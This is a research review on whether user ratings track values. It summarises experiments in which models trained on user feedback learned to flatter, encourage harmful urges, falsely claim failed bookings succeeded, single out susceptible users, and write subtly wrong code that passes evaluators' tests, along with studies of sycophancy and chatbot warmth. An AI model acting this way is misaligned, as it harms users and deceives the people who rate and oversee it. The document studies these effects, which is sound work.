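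The $180 average is not directly comparable with the gain in wellbeing, because it includes people who asked for $102 or more. They were not in the randomised comparison and may get more out of Facebook. Allcott and colleagues say it is not entirely clear whether the survey answers or the prices should take priority, and they note that other experiments have found it easy to manipulate the prices people name.

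A larger experiment suggests that the gain in wellbeing is real but small. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They paid some to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and others for one. The longer break improved reported emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, though the Instagram result was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Phone records showed that people spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly measured the effect of replacing one app with others, rather than the effect of giving up social media.

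### Stated criteria and rankings of AI replies

OpenAI's CoVal dataset allows a related comparison for AI assistants. To build it, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed them invented questions on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. For each question, participants ranked four possible replies, then rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. One criterion for the basic income question was that the reply should give arguments on both sides.

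The researchers combined the participants' ratings into a score that measures how well any reply meets the group's criteria. To test it, they prepared three replies to each question in a set of 140 of the originals: the first group's favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. They then asked 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, to rank the replies.

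People preferred the higher-scoring of two replies a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score matched the group's average ranking better, on about 75% of pairs, presumably because averaging cancels much of the variation between individuals. Predictions were also more reliable when the two scores were far apart. In the first round, the score matched the average ranking only about 60% of the time, but that round used different replies, so the two figures are hard to compare.

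The stated criteria therefore predict rankings, though only modestly for any one person. Because the score pools everybody's criteria, the remaining 40% can't be read as cases in which people failed to follow their own values. Someone who thinks a reply should take a side is being consistent when she prefers a one-sided reply that scores badly. The score doesn't show whether people follow their own criteria, and the gap between stated and inferred weights in the kidney study gives some reason to doubt that they do.

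The first round of CoVal could help to answer that question, because the same people ranked replies and rated criteria. But they rated the criteria immediately after ranking, so they may have favored whichever criteria justified the ranking they had just given. Their rankings also weren't conduct in the economist's sense, because they were judging replies to an imaginary user's question and didn't have to act on the reply they put first. A teacher might rank a frank reply about a lesson plan above a flattering one in a survey, but still ask for the flattering one when the lesson plan is her own.

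### When words and conduct agree

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the teacher values candour above comfort, and initially considers both answers equally likely. Suppose also that the teacher's rating and her conduct each indicate the right answer 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. So when they agree, they are right 94% of the time, compared with 80% for either measure alone.

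When a user's rating and her choice disagree, each is equally likely to be wrong, so the researcher needs some other reason to trust one more. If the researcher knew that the user usually made these choices when exhausted, and that they correctly reflected her values only 60% of the time, the rating would be right in 73% of disagreements. Evidence that she had chosen in advance, knew the alternatives and gave up something important would be a reason to give her choice more weight. A disagreement can also mean that the two measures concern different things, as when the students expected one career to make them happier but chose another for its purpose or status.

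The 94% figure depends on the errors being unrelated, and an assistant can make them related. If it praises her lesson plans too much, she may give it higher ratings and also come back more often. If it writes all her emails to parents for a year, she may get worse at writing them herself, and then both use it daily and sincerely say that it matters to her. Smaller acts, such as choosing to say goodbye to a chatbot, have the same weakness, because the chatbot's warmth could affect both the choice and the rating. The algorithm influenced even the tweets that Milli and colleagues used for comparison, since over time it affects which accounts people follow.

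In the extreme case, the same influence causes every error in both measures. The two measures then always agree but are right only 80% of the time, so the second adds no information. A company that checked the teacher's ratings against her return visits would find that they matched, and could easily take this as confirmation that the assistant was serving her well.

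## Formal models and simulated training on user ratings

Training on user ratings can produce an assistant that inflates both a user's ratings and her return visits, even if nobody intended to deceive her. Such training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common. If flattery scores well because it has changed the person giving the score, it becomes more common too.

### A ten-week example

Suppose the teacher shows the assistant a lesson plan every week for ten weeks and rates each reply from 1 to 10. At first she rates candid help 7 and flattery 6, because she would rather hear about a problem while she can still fix it. But one week of flattery changes her ratings, and from then on she gives flattery 9 and candid help 5.

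| Reply every week | First week | Each later week | Total | Total by her original standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid help | 7 | 7 | 70 | 70 |
| Flattery | 6 | 9 | 87 | 60 |

A system that plans one week ahead chooses candid help, which scores 7 to flattery's 6. If it plans two weeks ahead, it chooses flattery, which leads by 15 to 14, and over ten weeks flattery leads by 87 to 70. The teacher has then given a higher rating to a service that is worse by her original standards.

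Her rating of flattery could have risen from 6 to 9 in three ways:

- The assistant may have changed what she believes happened. She still wants candour, but she now thinks that her plans are excellent and that the praise is accurate.
- It may have changed what she values. She knows that the praise is inflated and has come to care more about encouragement than correction.
- It may have changed how she reports. Her opinion of flattery is the same as before, but she now rates each reply by the mood it leaves her in.

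In the score equation, new beliefs or values change her judgment, J, while new reporting habits change a, b or m. The right remedy depends on which of these changed. Being shown serious faults in a plan the assistant had praised would probably lead her to lower her rating if she had held a false belief, but not if she had come to prefer encouragement. Without such a test, her ratings are the same whether her beliefs, values or reporting habits changed. Kanwal and Tran make the related point that a system can satisfy expressed preferences either by respecting what people want or by shaping it.

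### A model of changing standards

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general model of such cases. It starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard description of a program that makes a series of decisions. An MDP has a set of situations (called states), a set of actions, the probabilities of where each action leads, and a fixed reward function that assigns a number to each step.

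Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their Dynamic Reward MDP adds a set of "cognitive states", written θ, which include anything about a person that affects how she evaluates a step, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. The expression

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a, taken in situation s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′. An action can therefore change the person as well as her circumstances. The teacher has two cognitive states, original and flattered, and flattery moves her from one to the other.

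Carroll and colleagues deliberately leave open which of these changes count as changes in preference, because existing methods of learning from human feedback cannot reliably distinguish them. They define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method would learn about her current evaluations, so it is closer to the teacher's rating, S, than to her judgment, J. This definition makes the model more general, but a change in "reward" within it does not necessarily mean that anyone's values have changed.

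Influence also needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues compare how a person's evaluations develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Under their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes her evaluations develop differently from that baseline. This includes accidental side effects, so an "incentive" here is a property of the objective and doesn't imply a motive. It is hard to say what doing nothing would mean for an assistant that someone uses every day. For the teacher, candid help can serve as the baseline, as ordinary news does in Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example.

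### How fixed-preference methods reward influence

Most training methods add up rewards as if they all came from one unchanging person. In practice, the person can change, and the way developers collect ratings determines which version of her gives each one. A thumbs-up after each reply reflects how the user feels at that moment. If developers train on the total, they reward the system for moving her into a state in which she gives more thumbs-ups. A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation reflects how she feels after the conversation has affected her, so her earlier objections may not count.

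Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Bob, who rates being left alone 10 and being shown conspiracy theories −100. After one exposure, he becomes a believer and rates further conspiracy theories 100. Over three rounds, his ratings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if he is shown conspiracy theories each time and 30 if he is left alone.

Adding up ratings can even favour an influence that the person never wants. In another of their examples, a person at first rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. After the influence, she rates them 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone both before and after the influence, but a system that influences her for nine rounds and leaves her alone in the tenth gets a total of 185, compared with 50 for leaving her alone throughout. We would expect the same ratings if the influence had only made her more lenient, adding 20 to a in the score equation.

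Developers who try to avoid these problems by training only on a user's initial preferences can still harm the user. Suppose a man begins using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses some unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one, even though it makes him miserable.

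Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these objectives only approximately match real training methods. In standard training with human feedback, for instance, paid raters often judge conversations they took no part in, so an assistant that influences a user does not necessarily influence the raters. The analysis fits best when users rate their own conversations, as the teacher does.

### How far ahead the system looks

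A system's horizon is the number of steps over which it tries to maximise its reward. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way to return to the first state. They prove that if the person's long-run average rating can be higher after the influence than it could ever be without it, then every optimal policy will influence her over a long enough horizon. The teacher meets this condition, because her weekly rating eventually reaches 9 with flattery but is 7 with candid help.

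An initial objection offers little protection. Bob's −100 rating applies only once, and by the third round, influencing him produces a higher total rating than not influencing him. If he had rated the first exposure −1,000, influencing him would still have produced the higher total eventually, although a system with a short horizon would not have done it.

Short horizons have their own problems. Suppose the teacher enjoys flattery at first and rates it 8, but then sees through it and gives every later reply 4. A system that looks one week ahead chooses flattery because its rating of 8 beats the 7 for candid help. Over ten weeks, flattery earns only 8 + 9 × 4 = 44, so a system that looks that far ahead chooses candid help. Clickbait similarly attracts clicks today but erodes trust later. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding it was one reason YouTube tried longer horizons. But a longer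 horizon can also allow slower kinds of influence, such as building a habit.

A system may also have a longer horizon than its designers realise. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, but it based each choice on how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a system keeps choosing the option with the best predicted long-term result, and developers keep retraining its predictions on what happens, it will eventually behave as if it were planning ahead, provided the predictions are fairly accurate. A company that picked each reply by its predicted effect on the teacher's rating at the end of the month would, in effect, be using a one-month horizon.

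### Eight notions of alignment

Since no horizon is safe in every case, Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose standards should count. The table applies them to the teacher over ten weeks:

| Notion | Standards that count | Candid help | Flattery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers in each week | 70 | 87 | Flattery |
| Final reward | Hers after the last week | 70 | 90 | Flattery |
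| Initial reward | Hers before the first week | 70 | 60 | Candid help |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the influence | 70 | 60 | Candid help |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers in each week, with influence forbidden | 70 | Forbidden | Candid help |
| Myopic reward | Hers this week, for this week's reply only | 7 | 6 | Candid help |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | 70 or 50 | 60 or 90 | Depends on the set |
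| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | 70 and 50 | 60 and 90 | Candid help |

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that no version of the person would rate the system's conduct below the baseline. Among the policies that meet this condition, ParetoUD picks one that can't be made better for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Flattery fails the condition because the original teacher would rate it 60, lower than the 70 she would give candid help.

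Final reward is the most permissive of the eight. Flattery scores highest under it even over a single week, because the teacher would judge that week by her standards at the end of it and give flattery 9. Asking for ratings later, once people have seen the results of a reply, may help correct false beliefs, but not if their standards have changed by then.

The five notions that choose candid help over flattery also reject demanding coaching in a case where most people would probably want the assistant to provide it. Suppose the choice is between quick fixes and coaching, with the same numbers as before. The teacher at first rates quick fixes 7 and coaching 6, because coaching is hard work. After a week of coaching she appreciates what she has learned, and from then on she rates coaching 9 and quick fixes 5. Real-time and final reward allow both flattery and coaching.

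Carroll and colleagues make this argument with Bob and with Diana, a tired woman whose AI personal trainer can nudge her off the couch. The two cases are mathematically identical, so a rule based only on the numbers must treat them alike, yet many people would approve of influencing Diana and not Bob. It would help to give the system information about how the change came about, such as whether it depended on a lie, because the philosophical tests of legitimate change depend on such facts. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could separate the cases, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant. Their doubt seems right for an assistant that people use for everything, though designers could still rule out obvious deception.

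Some of the notions that protect the teacher also fail if she starts from a different point. If another assistant has already flattered her for a year, more flattery wins by 90 to 50 under initial reward and by 9 to 5 under myopic reward. Natural shifts reward uses whatever standards she would have developed anyway, including bad ones, and gives the assistant no credit for helping her develop better ones.

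Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are safer, but they often leave a system with nothing useful to do. In five of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the system kept to the baseline all five times under constrained real-time reward and four times under ParetoUD. ParetoUD does allow some influence. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. But all possible versions of a person rarely agree, and ParetoUD gives a veto even to versions that only manipulation could produce.

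### Training on simulated users

These formal models show what training would favour if it worked perfectly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on simulated user ratings does to a real language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from that user's point of view, so no people took part.

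The researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They derived the thumbs from scores because the simulated users were bad at giving occasional thumbs when asked. They then used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a training method that works with separate good and bad examples, to make the model's replies more like those in the thumbs-up group and less like those in the thumbs-down group. They repeated the cycle with new conversations from the retrained model until ratings stopped rising.

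There were four settings, with about 128,000 starting situations:

| Setting | Situation | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants support for a harmful urge, such as drinking or stealing | Encourages the urge |
| Booking | A booking fails, but the user cannot see the error | Claims success, or talks the user out of the trip |
| Action advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leaves out the risks |
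| Politics | A user asks a loaded political question | Agrees strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering selling medication from work to buy tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and compared it to a temporary loan. Training also made Google's Gemma-2 models more harmful, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

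The experiments cover only part of the theory. Lying about a booking gives the user a false belief. In the therapy and political settings, the model mostly learned what the simulated user already rewarded, without needing to change her. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from deeper, more lasting changes to a person's preferences. Most conversations had only one or two exchanges. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase much. The teacher's case, in which flattery raises ratings only after it has changed her, therefore remains largely untested.

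The results also do not show that the model intended to manipulate anyone, and training on user ratings could produce the harmful advice without such intent. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and rarely included a plainly harmful motive. This is weak evidence either way, because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply.

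### Targeting the susceptible few

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that the model could exploit. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would appreciate hearing a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users susceptible, and gave the model notes that described each user as gullible or independent. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving the others sound advice.

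The model could identify susceptible users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In another version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use this difference. When the opening information was identical and the two groups were equal in size, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the rest. The model can therefore also harm users who would have rated honest advice well, by misclassifying them as susceptible.

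The researchers' forum summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, suggests that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share. A popular assistant with a million rated conversations would have 20,000 examples from a 2% minority, enough for a model to learn from. Training only on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations could increase that minority's influence. If a company pooled all its conversations and the susceptible 2% gave the highest ratings, they could supply up to 32% of the top sixteenth.

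Average ratings would barely show this. If flattery raised the ratings of the susceptible 2% of users from 6 to 9 and left everyone else's unchanged, the overall average would rise by only 0.06 points. The trained models' scores on general tests of sycophancy and toxicity changed little, and models trained with only 2% of users susceptible scored no differently from the original model. The remedies Williams and colleagues tried, including filters on the training data, had mixed results.

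### From simulated users to people

Experiments with simulated users can show that a fairly simple method of training on user ratings can lead a model to manipulate users. This was not obvious in advance, because the method relied on the model happening to produce harmful replies that its safety training discouraged. But these experiments don't measure how many real people would reward such replies, or how strongly. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble. The booking tool always failed, and in the action advice setting, users who did the harmful thing had a good experience and could then rate the assistant more highly. They acknowledge that both setups are somewhat unrealistic.

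*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users may agree with a model's mistakes, and that training can exploit this to raise approval without improving performance on the task. The model in the experiment may therefore have learned partly to please another language model. The experiment did not check this by having people rate replies from before and after training.

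Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users need to give exploitable feedback. Such people plausibly exist, but it is less certain that a model could identify them. In the simulations, the minority was usually clearly labelled and consistently rewarded bad advice. A real person might welcome encouragement to gamble one day and rate it a 1 a few days later, which would make the pattern harder to learn.

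*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a related experiment with real evaluators, compared how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after standard training on human feedback. In programming tasks, the trained model wrote partly incorrect programs that passed all the tests the evaluators had designed. Its code was also less readable and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for. This supports the idea that training can exploit false beliefs, but because the evaluators were checking correctness, it provides little evidence about whether training can change people's values.

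Research on persuasion gives some reason to expect smaller effects in people. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a forum review, covers the "foot in the door" technique, in which a small request prepares the way for a larger one. Several meta-analyses put its average correlation with compliance at 0.15 to 0.17, which explains only 2–3% of the variation. Making an excessive request first, so that the real one seems modest, got more people to agree but had no significant effect on what they did. That is only partly reassuring, because ratings are statements that commit people to nothing, so they may be easier to change than conduct.

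A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. The newsletter article *measuring models manipulation* describes a study in which researchers instructed models to manipulate users against the users' interests. The median shift in belief was 3.3 points, but the standard deviation was about 22. Some users may have been far more susceptible than others, although part of the spread could come from people answering inconsistently.

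No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment by Williams and colleagues with real users. Repeatedly training a model on real people's responses to harmful advice would be expensive and ethically difficult. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies people in the United States, Britain and India, using conversations about public policy, finance and health. It measures how often models use manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and behaviour change, but not whether training on ratings causes the manipulation. The closest real-world parallel to that training is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

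### Goodhart's law and ordinary error

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people use it as a target. Suppose an untrained assistant writes 100 kinds of reply. Ninety-nine are honest and receive ratings from 3 to 8 that match their quality. One is flattery, which deserves a 6 and gets a 9. Across all 100, the ratings are a very good guide to quality. But if training keeps only the kind with the highest rating, it keeps the flattery, the one kind whose rating is misleading, even though none of the ratings have changed.

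More ratings would average out ordinary measurement error, but they would not correct this. Suppose that the teacher's standards have changed, so that she gives flattery 9 and candid help 5, and that chance typically shifts the gap between two of her ratings by 2.4 points, twice the figure calculated earlier for life satisfaction. With one rating of each, candid help would have about a 5% chance of scoring higher by luck. With ten ratings of each, the chance would be less than one in a million. The extra data would make the company more certain that she rates flattery higher, which is true, and so more likely to choose the reply that she originally considered worse.

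Influence on the user also differs from a better-known form of Goodhart's law, in which the reward model is at fault. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes research from 2023 showing that if developers optimise too hard against a learned reward model, its scores stop reflecting true performance, because the system has found replies that the model overrates. A company can detect this by showing the replies to people, who will rate them lower than the model predicted. The same check would not detect influence on the user, because after several weeks of flattery the teacher would give the flattering replies a 9.

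## Randomised experiments that vary the assistant

A company can find out whether its assistant influences the people who rate it by randomly assigning them different assistants. The groups then start out alike on average in their values, moods and how leniently they rate, so any later gap too large to be luck must come from the assistants. These experiments used real people, whereas the simulated training used a language model in place of the user.

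An assistant could raise the average rating by making users more lenient, improving their opinion of it or lifting their mood. Random assignment does not show which term of the score equation the assistant changed. Experiments that record several outcomes are more informative, especially when a satisfaction rating rises and another outcome falls.

### Defending an answer they never gave

Some experiments from before chatbots show that a stated opinion can be easy to change. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps and readily explained why they had picked that face. The researchers called this choice blindness.

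It also works with moral opinions. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had 160 people rate moral statements on a trick form that reversed the meaning of two statements after people had answered. When people reviewed their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues then tested whether the altered opinion lasts. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. A week later, their views had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among people who had also given reasons for those answers. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same result.

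An assistant could have this effect without trickery if it made a mistake. Suppose it tells the teacher that she has always put her career before her evenings, and asks her why. If she accepts the description and starts giving reasons, she may come to hold the priority that the assistant wrongly attributed to her. She would then sincerely give it a high rating for how well it understands her. But the experiments show this effect only for opinions on particular political issues, over one week. Some participants may have had no firm view beforehand, in which case the false answer gave them a new view rather than replacing a value they already held.

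### Four weeks with a warmer or cooler chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied how ratings change when people use the same chatbot for weeks. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the model behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. Its replies ranged from formal and impersonal to warm, with jokes, expressions of feeling and claims to have had experiences of its own.

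They controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it processed a conversation. Multiplying the vector by 0.5 or 1 made the chatbot warmer, multiplying it by −0.5 or −1 made it cooler, and multiplying it by 0 left it unchanged. The researchers used a vector instead of written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users in their tests could talk a model out of instructions fairly easily. They randomly assigned each person one of the five settings. They also randomised whether the person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

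After each conversation, people rated how engaging the chatbot was from 0 to 100. The two warm versions scored 11 points higher than the two cool ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Scores for the warm versions fell by about 0.17 points per session, while scores for the cool ones rose by 0.19. A company that compared the two kinds of chatbot after a single session would have picked the same winner but overestimated its lead in the twentieth session nearly threefold.

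Averaged over the month, helpfulness ratings for the warm and cool versions were only 0.2 points apart, and this gap did not change detectably over time. If warmth had cheered people up or made them generous with every scale, their helpfulness ratings would have risen too. Apparently, people could enjoy a chatbot more without finding it more useful, so the wording of a rating question matters a lot. A warmer assistant would score higher if the teacher were asked each month how much she enjoys it, but probably not if she were asked how much it helps her.

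The 0.5 warmth setting was the most engaging, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3, close to the most appealing setting.

The experiment did not completely isolate warmth. In separate tests over a slightly wider range of settings, from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. Some of the early appeal may therefore have come from agreement rather than friendliness.

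### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues explain their results with a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure something gives, and wanting, the drive to get more of it. The two usually go together, but a gambler can feel a growing urge to gamble while enjoying it less.

The study measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot. Its main measure of wanting was what the researchers call separation distress, a weekly rating of how sad people felt that their conversations were over for the week. Separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cool ones. It also rose in every group, by about 2.5 points a week at the warmest setting and 1.3 at the coolest, according to the fitted model. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and this decline was faster with the warmer versions.

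Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. They were also about to lose a paid activity that 93% of them said they had enjoyed, so some of their sadness may have been about the study ending. But the study was ending for all five groups, so that does not easily explain why sadness rose more steeply with warmer chatbots.

The average pattern was less common among individuals. Kirk and colleagues sorted people by whether each measure had gone up or down over the month:

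| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers see signs of dependency in the 23% of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Liking fell for 41% of people and wanting rose for 68%, so 28% would have shown both changes by chance if the two were unrelated. The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. The 23% also includes people whose ratings barely changed. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more convincing. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cool one, one extra person showed the pattern. This effect is small, but it could matter for a product with millions of users.

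At the end of the month, people also rated how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future. Those who had used a warm version scored 5.8 points higher than those who had used a cool one, after adjustment for their answers before the study. This is good evidence of an induced preference change, because the researchers had asked beforehand and assigned the chatbots at random. However, the ratings are only predictions of what people would do. After a month with a friendly chatbot, some people may also have started to count ordinary chats as companionship, which would be a response shift. The researchers report no later measurement, so the preference may have faded within weeks.

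After the last task, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to their chatbot. Pay was fixed, so accepting took extra time for no extra money, but 44% accepted. They had reported much more separation distress than those who declined (66 points against 36), which suggests that these ratings had some validity.

However, the share of people who said goodbye did not differ significantly across the warmth settings. It was highest at the moderately warm setting, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some were probably being polite or were curious about what it would say. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 4% at the other settings.

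A further 1,506 people had only one session with a chatbot, and 86.5% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after the month of conversations as after a single one. Since 44% said goodbye after the month, this implies a rate of roughly 28% after one session. But people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Those willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may have been keener on chatbots from the start, so the comparison does not show that more exposure caused the higher rate of goodbyes.

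The same caution applies to wellbeing. In the randomised month-long study, warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, a score drawn mainly from questions about wellbeing, depression and anxiety. The estimate was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. That interval excludes an effect as large as the 0.09 that people gained by leaving Facebook for four weeks. Warmth also had no significant effect on loneliness and social connection. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, but this benefit shrank over the month.

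These results compare one chatbot with another. To judge whether a month of talking to any chatbot helps or harms people, we have to rely on the comparison with the single-session group, which was not randomised. The results do show that an assistant can change what its users want without changing their wellbeing scores. A company that monitored only wellbeing would have concluded that the warm and cool versions had the same effect on people.

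### Following an assistant's advice

An assistant can also influence what people do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in Britain talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, in one of eight conditions that varied whether the model had extra safety instructions, whether it aimed to give practical advice, and whether it knew personal details about the user. A control group discussed hobbies and interests.

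Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, which had also received some advice. People were slightly more likely to follow advice from a model that knew about them (77.7% against 73.6%). Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed it.

The difference of 16 points is more informative than the 75.6%, because if people in both groups exaggerate equally how much advice they follow, the exaggeration cancels out. But the groups had discussed different things. Someone with back pain has a better reason to act on a suggestion than someone chatting about photography, and may have been planning to take up swimming anyway. The experiment had no group that thought about a personal problem for 20 minutes without a chatbot, so it cannot show how many people would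 have done the same things on their own.

People who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better. The gap was the same size for advice about hobbies. Personal advice also had no lasting advantage in the wellbeing scores, which combined ten questionnaires. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored a little lower than the control group, partly because talking about hobbies had cheered the control group up. This difference had gone by the follow-up.

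So an assistant can change people's behaviour without improving their wellbeing, and they may still credit its advice with helping them. If the teacher praises her assistant's career advice and then applies for the job it suggested, her praise and her application are, even together, only weak evidence that the job fits her values.

The lack of a wellbeing benefit does not show that the advice was bad. People usually ask for career advice to improve their careers, and Luettgau and colleagues did not measure whether participants' careers improved. Two or three weeks is also a short time for a new job or a repaired marriage to affect a wellbeing score.

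### Being told one was right

Some of the strongest evidence that ratings can reward a harmful influence comes from research on sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 disputes in which members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts.

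They report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the requests for advice, human advisers approved in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. A relative increase of 49% would bring that to 58%, but every model approved at least 77% of the time. The models averaged 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. The Decoder, a technology news site, also gives the gaps for individual models in percentage points, from 38 to 55.

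The figure of 49 appears to be the average of the results for the three sets of material (48, 51 and 47). If so, it is not a simple comparison with people, because the researchers give no human rate for the harmful acts, and the human rate for the Reddit disputes was 0% only because they had selected cases in which the forum blamed the writer.

The percentages also leave out most of the replies. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives the underlying counts for the requests for advice. Between 57% and 86% of each model's replies took no explicit position, and neither did 68% of the human ones. Counting every reply gives a different picture:

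| Source of advice | Openly approved | Openly disapproved | No explicit position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |
| Human advisers | 12% | 19% | 68% |

The models approved about twice as often as people did. More strikingly, they almost never told a user who asked for advice that she was wrong. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer assistants may do better or worse.

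Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the writer in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives to a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of conversation. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unacceptable. The table shows how many points higher or lower people scored, on scales from 1 to 7, after a reply or chatbot that agreed with them:

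| Experiment | Sure of being in the right | Willing to make amends | Quality of the advice | Would use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of the reply varied | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, stated author varied | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the agreeing version more. A company that compared the two chatbots by user ratings would therefore choose the one whose users were less willing to apologise. When people discussed their own conflicts, a single conversation still had these effects, but they were smaller, probably because people knew more about what had happened and already had a view.

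The experiments do not show how much of this the agreeing chatbot caused. They had no neutral version, and the other chatbot in the live chats condemned everybody, whatever they had done. People's average certainty of being in the right was roughly 5.2 after the agreeing chatbot and 4.2 after the critical one. If it would have been 5.2 without any conversation, the critical chatbot caused the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

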